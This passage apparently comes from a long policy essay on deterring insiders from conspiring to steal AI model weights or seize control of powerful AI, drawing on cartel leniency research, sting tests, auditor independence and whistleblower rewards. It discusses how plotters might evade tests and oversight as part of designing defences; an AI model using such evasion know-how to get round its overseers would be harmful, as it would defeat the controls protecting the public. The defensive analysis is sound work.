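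Suppose that overseers send each approver a false offer once every five years on average, while a real plotter approaches each approver once in a thousand years. Approvers then receive 200 false offers for every real one. If a real plot has an even chance of success and would pay the approver $1 billion, accepting an offer of unknown origin is worth about $2.5 million on average. A penalty of that size is enough to deter the approver, whereas without tests it would have to be $1 billion. Dismissal alone might cost a senior engineer $2.5 million. Unlike random audits, which are weak against rare plots, false offers become more effective as real ones become rarer.

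The calculation fails if approvers can tell real offers from tests. A real offer would probably come from a friend or a superior. If all real offers came from such people but only one test in a hundred did, an approver who received an offer from a friend would face only two tests for every real offer, and the penalty would have to be $200 million. Some tests should therefore come through colleagues and managers, although this will damage trust among people who have to work together.

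To pass a test that uses a false offer, an approver should have to both refuse the offer and report it. If overseers fail approvers who stay silent, reporting becomes the safe response to any offer, which makes it more likely that someone will report a real plotter.

### Keeping tests fair and convincing

Courts in the United States can acquit a defendant whom government agents induced to commit a crime that the defendant was not already disposed to commit. A private employer's test does not usually fall under that rule, but a company that presses people until they give in will learn little about their honesty and may drive good approvers away. A few rules reduce the risk:

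- The tester makes the offer once, without threats or pleas, and drops it if the approver refuses.
- The overseers choose whom to test at random or on written evidence, so that a manager cannot use tests to remove a rival.
- An approver who misses a forged request receives training. One who accepts a bribe loses the post.
- A planted request points to decoy files, so that nothing dangerous happens if the panel approves it.

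The testers should also put a hash of each test plan in the tamper-evident log before the test begins. Otherwise, if an approver reports a real plotter, the plotter could claim to have been running a test. An offer that matches no logged plan is evidence of a crime.

Test requests become recognisable when the same people write them in the same way. They should copy the length, timing and small errors of genuine requests, and come from the accounts of engineers with real work histories. Approvers will tell each other about the tests they have seen, so the overseers should vary the tests and wait before revealing them. A second team can plant its own tests without telling the first. If approvers catch 99 percent of the first team's tests but only 70 percent of the second's, they have probably learned to spot the first team's style.

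Rahman concedes that contracts of this kind are vulnerable to collusion. Whoever knows which violations are planted can tell the monitor, and in the basic two-person version nothing can stop the monitor from buying that information. If a tester sold the list of tests to the approvers, they could safely refuse the remaining offers on it and trust that any other offer was real. As few people as possible should know about each test, and none of them should serve as approvers.

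### Making a bribe hard to price

A plotter also has to guess how large a bribe to offer. In *Making Corruption Harder*, Ortner and Chassang (2018) show that overseers can exploit this uncertainty by secretly giving monitors different incentives to be honest.

Suppose an engineer would gain $100,000 from a forbidden use of a model and lose $400,000 if an approver reported it. The approver can hide the evidence in exchange for a bribe, but overseers discover one cover-up in four, and the approver then loses a bonus. If everyone knows that the bonus is $400,000, hiding the evidence costs the approver $100,000 on average, so the engineer would have to offer at least that much and would make no profit. A smaller bonus would not deter the engineer.

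The overseers could instead give the $400,000 bonus to one approver in four, chosen in secret, and nothing to the rest. An engineer who offers $100,000 still makes no profit. An engineer who offers a few dollars succeeds with three approvers in four and gains almost $100,000, but the fourth reports the offence, which leaves the engineer $300,000 worse off. The gains and losses cancel out on average. The secret bonuses therefore deter the engineer as well as the universal bonus did, but cost an average of $100,000 per approver instead of $400,000. With the best possible spread of bonuses, the average falls to about $55,000, according to the formula in Ortner and Chassang.

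Secret pay can also backfire. Approvers differ in how much they dislike taking bribes, which a plotter also cannot see. If few approvers have weak scruples and many have strong ones, cutting some bonuses may make more approvers cheap to bribe than raising others makes expensive, in which case a uniform bonus is better. Unequal pay for the same work may also seem unfair and make approvers more willing to accept a bribe.

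Ortner and Chassang suggest varying the scrutiny instead, which works equally well in their analysis. Everyone would receive the same pay, but some approvers would face much closer checks, and a plotter would not know which. They compare this to a New York operation in which police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. An AI company could similarly place a few undercover approvers in the pool.

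The savings in the example depend on a punishment larger than the gain from the crime. Such a punishment is realistic for an engineer who misuses computing time but not for someone who might gain a billion dollars. Secret incentives are therefore more useful against the small corrupt deals that plotters use to find out whom they can trust.

### Keeping the auditors independent

Auditors can be corrupt too, especially when the people they audit choose and pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to cause heavy pollution had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The rules already required a form of rotation, barring firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off dishonest auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found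 that 29 percent of the readings under this system falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Factories often paid less for an audit than honest measurements would have cost.

The researchers and the state regulator changed the auditing system for a randomly chosen half of 473 factories. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the colleges'. False reports of compliance were about 80 percent less common than under the old system, and the factories reduced their pollution.

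Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so recruiting better auditors does not explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues tested the changes only together, so they cannot say how much each contributed. They argue that each part supports the others. For instance, repeat measurements give an auditor little reason to be honest if factories can still choose auditors known for leniency.

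An AI developer could copy most of this. It would pay a fixed sum into a fund to cover the next several years, and a body with no role in approvals would appoint the auditors and assign cases to them at random. A second firm would re-examine a fifth of the cases. The auditors would send their findings to the board and an outside regulator at the same time, so that no manager could edit or delay them. These measures would not make the auditors independent if one leader controlled the appointments, the fund and the regulator.

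Brazil's programme also has auditors work in teams of ten to fifteen, which makes a private deal harder, and the central office, rather than the team, decides which projects to inspect. Auditors of AI approvals should likewise have no power to drop a case. If an AI model does some of the reading, the people under audit should not be able to retrain it.

Adding layers of auditors can fail to prevent collusion. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) considers a chain of guardians in which each watches the next. Monitoring is impossible in this model, however long the chain, if no guardian has ethical motives, neighbours can make corrupt deals, and rewards and punishments are limited in size.

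Auditors often have ethical motives, and overseers can make collusion harder by having two auditors with different employers review the same approval, without either learning who the other is. A plotter must then find and corrupt both, and either one can expose the attempt. Neither auditor needs access to the model's weights, and granting it would increase the number of people able to steal them.

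## Offering leniency to conspirators who confess

Conspirators already have the evidence of a plot that an auditor has to search for. They know who made the offer, what it was worth and when the forbidden request will arrive. Leniency gives them a reason to reveal this, because the first to confess escapes some or all of the punishment. Most of the evidence on how well leniency works comes from cartels, groups of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high.

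### The race to confess

The US Department of Justice first offered leniency to cartel members in 1978, but officials kept wide discretion over who would receive it, and very few firms applied. In 1993 the department made immunity automatic for the first firm to report a cartel that nobody was investigating. A firm could also qualify during an investigation if the department did not yet have enough evidence to make a conviction likely. Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* reports that applications rose more than tenfold. The European Union's 1996 programme offered uncertain reductions in fines and had little success. After a 2002 reform made immunity for the first firm almost automatic, applications there also rose about tenfold.

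American firms that confess second receive no immunity, although courts may reduce their penalties if they cooperate. The European Union gives later firms smaller reductions for valuable evidence. A firm that waits until it has assembled a full case could lose first place, so it can reserve a place in the queue, called a marker, with a first declaration and add evidence afterwards. The European Union began to allow this in 2006, according to *Corporate Leniency Programs for Antitrust* (Hinloopen, Onderstal and Soetevent, 2023).

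Since 1994, employees in the United States have also been able to seek immunity for themselves. This immunity does not cover their employer or fellow managers, so a firm in a cartel risks being reported by its own staff as well as by its partners. Individual immunity is the closer model for approvers, who would conspire as individuals.

Spagnolo argues that leniency exploits a conspiracy's dependence on its members' continued cooperation. A lone thief needs only to expect a profit, but conspirators must also each prefer keeping their agreement to breaking it, because no court will enforce it. The authorities can often make at least one member prefer to break the agreement, even with penalties far too small to make the crime unprofitable.

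### How much trust silence requires

Suppose that two conspirators will each gain 5 if both stay silent, and that no outside investigator will ever find them. If one reports, the reporter receives immunity and gives up the gain, while the other pays a fine of 10. Let t be the chance that the partner stays silent. Silence is then worth, on average,

5t − 10(1 − t)

compared with zero for reporting first. Silence pays only if t is above 10/15, or about 0.67. With a fine of 100, the figure rises to 100/105, or about 0.95. For any fine F and gain G, the threshold is F/(F + G).

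Without leniency, the reporter would pay the fine too, so neither conspirator would have a selfish reason to report. Each could count on the other's silence even if they were strangers. Under Becker's rule, a fine has no effect when the chance of conviction is zero. Leniency allows the fine to deter anyway, because each conspirator now risks being reported by the other.

The example assumes that anyone who decides to report does so before the other conspirator. If both might report at the same moment, each with an even chance of receiving immunity, reporting becomes less attractive and the thresholds fall to 0.5 and 0.91. Extra conspirators make silence riskier. To be 67 percent sure that two partners who decide independently will both stay silent, a conspirator has to be 82 percent sure of each. With four partners, the conspirator has to be 90 percent sure of each.

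The threshold is only 2 percent under the earlier figures for a seizure of AI, in which each conspirator either gains $1 billion or suffers a penalty as bad as losing $20 million. Someone who thought betrayal was almost certain might still stay silent. Leniency therefore needs to be combined with safeguards that make the plot likely to fail for other reasons. The table shows how much trust a conspirator with two partners needs under these figures, if every failure leads to punishment.

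| Chance of success if nobody reports | Trust needed in both partners together | Trust needed in each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 99% |
| 3% | 65% | 81% |
| 5% | 39% | 63% |
| 10% | 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 4% | 20% |

If reviewers and a mandatory waiting period cut the chance of success from 10 to 3 percent, the trust needed in both partners more than triples. If the chance falls below about 2 percent, the penalty deters even people who trust each other completely.

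### How leniency can make collusion cheaper

Any reduction in punishment also weakens deterrence. If an approval body halved the punishment of every conspirator who confessed, the punishment in the same example would deter only plots with less than a 1 percent chance of success, instead of 2 percent.

Motta and Polo studied this trade-off in a 2003 model that Spagnolo describes. Leniency for firms already under investigation reduces the fines that a cartel can expect, but it also makes convictions easier and leaves investigators more time to find other cartels. In the model, these benefits usually outweigh the reduction in expected fines. That result is less reassuring for AI, where plots should be so rare that investigators will have few others to find.

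Restricting immunity to the first person who reports limits how many conspirators escape punishment, and *On the Design of Leniency Programs* (Chen and Rey, 2012) confirms that the restriction is useful. The paper also shows that some leniency is always desirable before an investigation begins, and that it is worth keeping during an investigation if investigators are unlikely to succeed without a confession. Approvers who collude in private conversation leave little evidence, so investigations of them would probably fail without a confession.

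Leniency can also help conspirators enforce a bargain. A plotter who pays a bribe in advance normally has no hold over an approver who keeps the money and refuses to consent, because reporting the approver would send the plotter to prison too. If leniency spares the plotter, the threat to report becomes believable and the approver has a reason to consent. Buccirossi and Spagnolo found that moderate leniency can make one-off corrupt deals possible in this way. The danger is serious for AI because the plotters in a one-off seizure would otherwise have little hold over each other.

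### Leniency in laboratory cartels

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested leniency on students in Stockholm and Rome. The students played firms in pairs and chose prices from 0 to 12. Without collusion, theory predicted that both would charge 3 and earn 100 points a period. If both charged 9, each earned 180, but a student who secretly cut the price to 7 earned 296 and left the partner with 20. After each period, the pair had an 85 percent chance of staying together.

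Two students formed an illegal cartel if they agreed to discuss prices, which they could do only by proposing minimum prices. Either could report the cartel secretly before seeing the other's price, or openly afterwards. The authority had a 10 percent chance of finding an unreported cartel in each period, and it fined each member 200 points. Under leniency, a student who reported alone paid nothing, while two who reported together each paid half the fine.

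| Result | No enforcement | Fines only | Fines and leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students trying to form a cartel when they had none | 84% | 57% | 38% |
| Pairs in a cartel in an average period | 96% | 58% | 26% |
| Students who broke the price agreement and secretly reported | No reporting | 0.2% | 70% |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Average price overall | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

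Leniency deterred many cartels, but those that still formed were more stable, with members breaking 37 percent of price agreements, compared with 56 percent under no enforcement. One reason is that members who cheated and also reported the cartel destroyed their partner's trust. Students who cheated after a period of cooperation later earned about 119 points a period under leniency, compared with 160 under fines alone. Because the remaining cartels were more stable, overall prices under leniency were no lower than under no enforcement. Prices approached the competitive level only in a version that also paid the member who reported.

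The price difference between cartels with and without leniency is partly an artefact of how cartel prices were counted. A report ended the cartel, so the low prices in the price war that followed were left out. But the drop in cheating suggests that if a plot among approvers survives the offer of leniency, its members may trust each other unusually well.

A follow-up, *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2011), raised the fine to 1,000 points and, in some versions, cut the authority's chance of finding a cartel to zero. Even with no chance of detection by the authority, attempts to form a cartel were nearly 50 percentage points less common with leniency than with no enforcement, and 25.8 percentage points less common than with the same fine and no leniency. All twenty students who broke a price agreement in this version also reported the cartel.

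Adding a 2 percent chance of detection reduced attempts by 16 points without leniency, but by a statistically insignificant 2.9 points with it. The size of the fine mattered more than the chance of detection. When the researchers cut the fine to 200 and raised detection to 10 percent, which kept the average official fine the same, attempts under leniency rose by 9.3 points.

They attribute this to distrust. They calculate a trust threshold, which is how likely a member must think it is that the partner will stay loyal for loyalty to be worthwhile. It depends on what a loyal member loses if the partner is disloyal and what a cheat gives up by betraying a loyal partner. If cheating means cutting the price from 9 to 7, the threshold in this game is about 31 percent without leniency. It is about 66 percent when there is leniency, the fine is 1,000 and there is no outside detection.

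The fine was nearly twice the extra profit a student could expect from colluding throughout a match. In the earlier AI example, the penalty is only one-fiftieth of the prize. The experiment therefore supports heavy penalties, but it does not show that leniency alone would deter a seizure.

The study also found signs that conspirators use reports to punish each other. With a fine of 200 and no leniency, 59 percent of students tried to form a cartel when they could report it, but only 32 percent did when they couldn't. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that cartels were safer to join when members could punish someone who cheated, even at some cost to themselves.

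### When conspirators can talk freely

Real conspirators can discuss more than prices. In *Leniency Programs and the Design of Antitrust*, Dijkstra, Haan and Schoonbeek (2021) let 140 students in Groningen chat by computer about anything, including whether to report. Each pair stayed together for at least twenty periods. If both students charged the top price, each earned 5 points per period. The fine for collusion was 9 points, and a cartel that neither student reported had a 15 percent chance of being detected in each period.

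On average, 86 percent of pairs were in a cartel when there was no authority, 38.5 percent when there was an authority, and 25 percent when the authority also offered leniency. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant. Leniency did delay cartels, and the first formed in period 8.7 on average instead of period 4.4.

These students rarely betrayed each other, breaking about 8 percent of their price agreements under leniency. Of the pairs that chatted, 73 percent agreed not to report if an investigation began. One pair agreed in a single chat to charge the top price for the rest of the game, never talk again, and report only to punish a cheat. Even after the authority broke up a cartel, prices usually stayed close to the cartel level. An approval body that discovers a plot should therefore remove everyone involved, since people who have learned to trust each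 other may not need to discuss the next plot.

The experiment does not prove that leniency is useless among people who can talk. Each version had only 17 or 18 pairs, so a fall from 38.5 to 25 percent could be a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm. The students also could not report until prices were visible, which made it harder to cheat and confess at the same time. And because every pair could chat, the effect of free conversation can only be estimated by comparison with other studies. Hinloopen and colleagues cite a second experiment, published in 2021, in which leniency also worked less well when people could talk freely.

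*Impact of Leniency Programs and Follow-on Damages on Cartel Deterrence* (Brisset and Peterlé, 2025) used a similar game with 118 participants in France to test what happens when a cartel's customers can also sue for damages, which immunity from fines may not cover. All participants could chat and apply for leniency, so the experiment cannot show whether leniency works.

| Who pays the reporter's share of damages | Pairs in a cartel | Members who reported when they could |
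|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because there are no lawsuits | 26.5% | 30% |
| The reporter | 48% | 11% |
| The other member | 59% | 13% |
| A public fund | 35% | 18% |

The threat of lawsuits seems to have encouraged cartels when it should have discouraged them. Brisset and Peterlé suggest that partners who had less reason to report were easier to trust. Cartels were most common when the reporter was protected by making the other member pay for both, so protecting the reporter was not enough on its own. With a public fund, the number of cartels fell to a level not significantly different from that in the version without lawsuits.

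By contrast, *The Effects of Private Damage Claims on Cartel Activity* (Bodnar, Fremerey and colleagues, 2021), an earlier experiment with groups of three, found that lawsuits led to fewer cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. Protecting whoever reported the cartel from damages avoided this drawback. In both experiments, people reported less often when confessing exposed them to lawsuits, although the drop in the earlier one was not statistically significant.

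A few approvers who have worked together for years resemble the students who could chat. They can meet in person, learn whom to trust and promise each other never to confess, so the weaker results are the better guide to their behavior. A large pool of approvers from different employers, with panels drawn at random, is closer to the experiments with restricted messages, because a plotter would have to recruit people they barely know. Approvers also face prison, a much heavier penalty than the few euros the students could lose.

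### Evidence from real cartels

Nobody can count the cartels that leniency prevented. A rise in convictions may mean the authorities are catching a larger share of cartels, or that there are more cartels to catch. Two studies from 2009 tried to get around this problem and reached different conclusions. Miller used changes in the number of detected cartels to estimate the effect of the 1993 US reform. Bigoni and colleagues report that the study found a significant increase in deterrence.

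Brenner studied 61 cartels that the European Commission fined between 1990 and 2003. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter after the Commission's leniency programme began in 1996, but he found no increase in the number of cartels detected. Hinloopen and colleagues take this to mean that the programme did little to deter cartels at first. The American and European findings may both be right, because the American programme offered automatic immunity where individuals faced prison, while the early European one offered uncertain discounts on fines.

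Newer research has mostly examined who confesses. Jiménez, Ojeda-Cabral and Ordóñez-de-Haro studied 132 cartels that the Commission penalised between 1996 and 2020. According to Hinloopen and colleagues, cartels were more likely to confess when they faced higher fines, although higher fines made ringleaders less likely to confess. Cartels were also more likely to confess when their members belonged to a more diverse set of corporate groups, which is another reason to recruit approvers from different employers.

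Conspirators also adapt to leniency. A 2016 study found that repeat offenders in Europe received larger fine reductions, perhaps because they had learned to use the system. A 2022 study found that firms bought more minority stakes in each other after their countries adopted effective leniency programmes, possibly to hold cartels together. Approvers could likewise strengthen a conspiracy by investing in the same company, so overseers should require them to disclose shared financial interests.

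Applications for leniency in Europe have fallen considerably in recent years. One suggested cause is a 2014 law that made it easier for cartel victims to sue. Marvão and Spagnolo warn of a different problem they call "leniency inflation." If too many members of the same cartel receive reduced penalties, none has much reason to confess quickly.

### Who can promise immunity

The airline Lufthansa confessed to joining an air cargo cartel and avoided every fine, but Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, then sued it for €1.76 billion. Bodnar and colleagues ask whether Lufthansa would have confessed if it had expected the lawsuit. An approver who confessed would face a similar risk. The developer can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. A prosecutor, in turn, may be unable to stop investors from suing or another country from bringing criminal charges.

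For corruption cases, Spagnolo (2016) recommends a "one-stop-point" where people can report several crimes at once and receive leniency for all of them. For AI approvals, a law could create such an office, with immunity for every offence a plot is likely to involve, such as bribery, computer crime and trade-secret theft. The developer could also promise in each approver's contract not to sue the first conspirator who confesses. If several countries run a project together, their founding agreement should commit each country to honour immunity that another grants.

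The office should follow published rules, because few firms applied to the American programme of 1978, which left leniency to officials' discretion. Neither the chief executive nor the head of government should be able to withdraw immunity or see who has applied, because either might be leading the plot. A second office in another branch of government would give approvers somewhere to go if they distrust the first.

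An approver who contacts the office should receive a marker at once and have perhaps two days to supply evidence. If the corrupt request is still in its compulsory wait, investigators can gather proof during the wait and stop the request before the wait ends. Stopping it immediately would warn the other conspirators. To prevent disputes over who came first, the office could enter a hash of its list of reports in the tamper-evident log every hour. It should do this even when the list is empty, so that plotters who read the log can't tell from an entry whether anyone has come forward.

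### Instigators and silent witnesses

Policies differ on whether the person who started a conspiracy can receive immunity. When Spagnolo compared them in the mid-2000s, the United States excluded ringleaders, while the European Union excluded only those who had forced others to join. Excluding ringleaders seems fair, and it stops them from using leniency to threaten a reluctant approver. But recruits then know that the ringleader will not confess first.

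Bigoni and colleagues tried excluding the student who had proposed the cartel from leniency. Leniency deterred as many cartels as before, but prices rose. They treat this result as preliminary because the cartels had only two members, so exclusion left only one able to claim immunity and there was no race to confess first. In another experiment that Hinloopen and colleagues cite, excluding ringleaders encouraged firms to become ringleaders.

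One compromise would spare an instigator prison for confessing first, but still impose dismissal and a permanent ban on access to powerful AI. An instigator who feared betrayal would have good reason to accept. But an instigator who threatened to confess to punish a hesitant approver would have to give up their own career to do it, which makes the threat less believable. Anyone who used violence or blackmail to recruit an approver should receive no leniency.

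An approver who refuses an offer and reports it at once has done nothing wrong and needs no leniency, although they may need protection from retaliation. Someone who refuses but says nothing is a harder case. Severe punishment for silence would encourage prompt reports, but it would also give someone who hesitated for a week a reason to hide the offer for good, and the plotter could threaten to expose them.

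The rules could require approvers to report an offer to collude within two days and treat a late report as a minor breach. An approver who stays silent should lose the post if the overseers learn of the offer some other way. Prison should be for people who accepted a bribe, consented to the forbidden act or helped to conceal the plot.

If someone who refused to join a conspiracy reports it, the first conspirator to confess should still be able to get immunity. The person who refused may know only one conspirator's name, and investigators will need a conspirator to identify the others.

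### The last moment to confess

Immunity that remains available after a plot has failed works like insurance, because conspirators can carry out the plot and confess only if it fails. If three conspirators are equally likely to confess first, the average penalty falls by a third, from $20 million to $13.3 million in the earlier example. The penalty then deters only plots with less than a 1.3 percent chance of success.

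Full immunity should therefore end before the point of no return. Nobody can be sure when a plot will reach that point, so the rules should tie the cutoff to an event that a machine records. For copying weights, the cutoff could be the end of the compulsory wait, just before the copy begins. For changing what a model obeys, it could be just before anyone uses the changed model.

A conspirator who confesses after that could still receive a smaller reduction if the confession helps recover the weights or shut down the model. The reduction might start at half the sentence and shrink each day. Without any reduction, someone who regretted a theft would have little reason to reveal the files' location before anyone used them.

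A longer wait after the vote gives conspirators more time to lose their nerve. Even if a plotter follows Machiavelli's advice and tells the approvers about the plot only minutes before they vote, a week's wait gives each of them time to wonder whether one of the others has already called the office to confess.

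## Paying rewards for reports

Immunity spares a conspirator the penalty, but one who trusts the others completely and expects the plot to succeed still does better by staying silent. Immunity also gives no reason to report to an engineer who notices a strange request and has done nothing wrong. A reward, a payment on top of any immunity, can give both a reason to report.

In the earlier two-person example, each conspirator gained 5 if both stayed silent and paid 10 if the other reported. If the first to report also receives a reward R, silence pays only when

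5t − 10(1 − t) > R

where t is the chance that the partner stays silent. With immunity alone, t has to be above 0.67. A reward of 2 raises that threshold to 0.8, and a reward of 5 raises it to 1. Above 5, reporting is better even for someone who is certain of the partner's silence.

### Why pay individuals

*The impact of leniency and whistle-blowing programs on cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2006) compares rewards for firms with bounties for their employees. In the model, two firms deal with each other repeatedly and can collude only by communicating, which leaves evidence. A firm that reports the cartel loses its future profits from collusion, because its partner will never collude with it again. The reward has to cover this loss, minus what the firm gains by secretly undercutting its partner as it reports.

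The payoffs in the Stockholm and Rome experiment described earlier show how large such a reward can be. A cartel member earned 180 points a period, or 160 after subtracting the average fine, compared with 100 under competition. With an 85 percent chance that each period would lead to another, the 60 extra points were worth 340 over all later periods. Undercutting the partner immediately earned 136 extra points. The smallest reward that would break the cartel is therefore 340 − 136, or 204 points. As the chance of another period approaches certainty, the required reward grows without limit.

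Bounties for employees can have the same effect for less money. Suppose that four employees at a firm know about the cartel and that the authority will pay the first one to report it. To keep them quiet, the firm has to pay each of the four as much as the bounty, although the authority would pay it only once. If the firm can also confess and receive immunity, it can avoid this cost. A bounty of just over 51 points, a quarter of 204, is then enough to break the cartel.

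Combining the bounty with leniency matters because employees who expect to stay with the firm can collect hush money over many years. Without leniency, a firm that broke the price agreement would still have to pay for their silence, so the bounty would reduce the cartel's profits without making it less stable.

Approvers conspire as individuals, but their plot may need other people, such as an engineer to prepare the files or a network administrator to ignore the traffic. Paying these people in advance does not secure their silence, since they can keep the money and report anyway. A promise of later payment is worth something only if the plot succeeds. If a witness could collect $10 million for reporting, and the plot has a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the plotter has to promise that witness $100 million to match the reward. Five witnesses would cost $500 million. A plotter who can give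 their work to AI systems avoids this expense, so rewards deter plots less as plots need fewer people.

Rotating approvers makes their silence more expensive to buy. Aubert and colleagues point out that colluding firms would rather keep informed employees in their jobs, because anyone about to leave has to be paid the full value of the bounty to stay silent. If approvers serve fixed terms, a plotter can't save money by keeping them in place. Bounties also encourage people to keep evidence, which would help an approver who might otherwise have only a spoken hint to report.

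Rewards also encourage people to search for evidence. If one approval body in a thousand faces a real plot each year, a $10 million reward makes it worth spending up to $10,000 a year on a search that is sure to uncover any plot. Some of this searching would be useful, but Aubert and colleagues warn that employees may hunt for evidence when they should be working, and that suspicion can damage cooperation in innocent firms.

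### Rewards in the laboratory

Bigoni and colleagues tested a reward on 48 of the students in their experiment. The rules were the same as in the leniency version, except that if only one student reported a cartel, that student also collected the 200 points their partner had to pay.

| Result | Leniency | Leniency and rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Students trying to form a cartel when they had none | 38% | 48% |
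| Students who broke the price agreement | 37% | 78% |
| New cartels that a member reported at once | 76% | 98% |
| Average price overall | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The students formed 120 cartels under the reward and reported 118 of them in the first period. Another lasted one period longer. Only one pair never reported, and it colluded for the seven periods that remained before the computer formed new pairs. Rewards were the only policy in the experiment that brought average prices significantly below those in the version with no enforcement.

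The reward was 200 points, slightly below the 204 needed under the formula to break a cartel between partners who trust each other perfectly. Almost every cartel broke anyway, presumably because few students trusted each other that much.

The reward did not reduce attempts to form a cartel, because many students proposed one in order to cheat their partner and collect the money. But pairs without a cartel formed one that kept prices high for at least one period only 1.7 percent of the time under rewards, compared with 5.3 percent under leniency. Bigoni and colleagues consider it somewhat implausible that real firms would set such traps. An approver setting one seems more plausible, since proposing a plot to a colleague takes one conversation.

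The students could discuss only prices, as in the other versions, so the experiment does not show whether a reward would divide people who can talk freely. Because the reward equalled the fine, partners could still have cooperated easily by taking turns to report and sharing the proceeds, but no pair did.

### The US antitrust programme and its relatives

The Justice Department announced its first rewards for reporting antitrust crimes in July 2025, in partnership with the US Postal Service. The crime must affect the Postal Service, its revenues or its property, but routine mailings connected with a scheme can meet this requirement, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026). An informant who volunteers original information that leads to criminal fines or other recoveries of at least $1 million may receive 15 to 30 percent of the money collected.

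The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment* describes the first award, made in January 2026. An informant received $1 million after EBLOCK, an online auction company for used cars, agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine. The award was about 30.5 percent of the fine, slightly above the programme's stated maximum, and the announcement does not explain why. Employees at a firm EBLOCK had bought were sharing confidential bids with another company, agreeing on the most either would bid, and placing fake bids under real dealers' names. EBLOCK did not act immediately to stop them.

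A Justice Department official said that employees now have a reason to reach the authorities before their companies do. Aubert and colleagues hoped to create this competition to report first. But the conspiracy had ended in February 2022, almost four years before the payment. Authorities can still punish a cartel after a late report, but a report of an AI seizure has to reach them before the seizure becomes irreversible.

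American reward programmes differ in how they treat people who took part in the crime. The Justice Department's Criminal Division started a programme in 2024 that excludes anyone who "meaningfully participated", though people with a minimal role may still qualify. The antitrust programme has no such general exclusion. An approval body should follow the antitrust programme here, because a recruited conspirator may be the only person who knows when the forbidden request will arrive.

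Most older reward programmes pay only after the case, any forfeiture of assets and the appeals are over. In October 2026 the Justice Department began to offer $10,000 to $30,000 for tips about health care fraud and fraud against certain government programmes, paid once a tip leads to criminal charges (Justice Department, 2026). According to the department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), the case does not have to produce a large fine, and the informant can still qualify for a bigger award later. Active participants in the fraud are not eligible.

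Rewards for reporting securities fraud and fraud against Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, have been used for longer. The Securities and Exchange Commission issued fourteen award orders between 22 and 30 September 2026, according to *SEC Continues Flood of Whistleblower Awards* (Smoak, 2026). This is good evidence that the commission pays informants, which matters to anyone deciding whether to come forward. But the number of awards, like the number of cartel convictions, does not measure deterrence. The False Claims Act, which covers Medicare, gives informants a share of what the government recovers. Aubert and colleagues note that this share can be large even compared with an employee's lifetime salary.

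### How much to offer an approver

A reward for approvers has to compete with what a conspirator expects from the plot. In the earlier notation, s is the chance that the plot succeeds if nobody reports it, G is one conspirator's share and F is the penalty. A conspirator who trusts the others completely will prefer to report if

R > sG − (1 − s)F

The table uses the same figures as before, a share of $1 billion and a penalty as bad as losing $20 million. The last column assumes that the conspirator has two partners and is 80 percent sure of each.

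| Chance of success if nobody reports | Reward needed with complete trust | Reward needed with 80% trust in each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.4 million | None |
| 3% | $10.6 million | None |
| 5% | $31 million | $13 million |
| 10% | $82 million | $45 million |
| 50% | $490 million | $306 million |

Good locks and careful reviewers therefore make rewards affordable. If they hold a plot's chance of success to 3 percent, a reward of about $11 million is enough to outbid the plotters. The overseers also have to compensate the informant for any losses from reporting. Someone who expects to lose a career worth $10 million would need about $21 million in total, and twice that if they think they have only an even chance of being paid.

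A percentage of the fine would rarely produce such sums. If three conspirators each had $5 million and lost all of it in fines, a 30 percent reward would be $4.5 million, and the informant might wait years for it. A plot that reviewers stop during the compulsory wait may cause no financial loss and lead to no large fine, and nobody will collect a fine if a plot succeeds.

The money therefore has to be in place beforehand. The average yearly cost is small compared with the reward, because real plots should be very rare. If each approval body faces one plot in a thousand years, and someone reports 90 percent of plots, a $21 million reward costs an average of about $19,000 per body per year. A fund shared by twenty such bodies would pay out about once every 56 years.

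AI developers are the obvious contributors to a reward fund, since their systems create the risk. Each could pay a fixed sum into a common trust, and governments could promise to refill it after it pays a reward. No developer should be able to withdraw its contribution, because otherwise its chief executive could empty the fund shortly before a plot. Part of the money should be held in another country by trustees whom neither the chief executive nor the head of government can dismiss.

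Aubert and colleagues warn that the authority may lack the money for large rewards or refuse to pay them, and that the public may object to enriching the guilty. Secret deals would avoid public anger, but informants would be less sure of being paid. Aubert and colleagues therefore suggest making rewards enforceable in court. An approver's contract could state the amount and name the trust that holds it. The trust could pay a first instalment, perhaps $1 million, within days of investigators confirming part of the report, and the rest once they establish that the plot was real. Payment should not depend on a conviction, since the conspirators might flee.

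### When the prize is political power

No sum of money is certain to persuade someone who wants to rule a country or who believes that a coup would save it. The table is little help with such people, because no dollar figure for G describes what they want. A reward can still persuade others who know about the plot. For example, the administrator who has to disable an alarm for a power-seeking chief executive may want only a comfortable retirement.

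Recruits also have reason to doubt that the winner will keep a promise of high office. Suppose a recruit values a promised ministry at $1 billion but thinks he has only an even chance of getting it if the plot succeeds. If the plot has a 10 percent chance of success, this doubt lowers the reward needed for him to report it from $82 million to $32 million.

A plotter can respond to rewards by approaching only people who share the cause. Money is less likely to sway these people, but there are fewer of them, and the plotter may misjudge someone's beliefs. Drawing panels at random from different employers makes sympathizers harder to find. If a leader has filled the whole pool with devoted followers, a larger reward will probably achieve very little.

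### False reports

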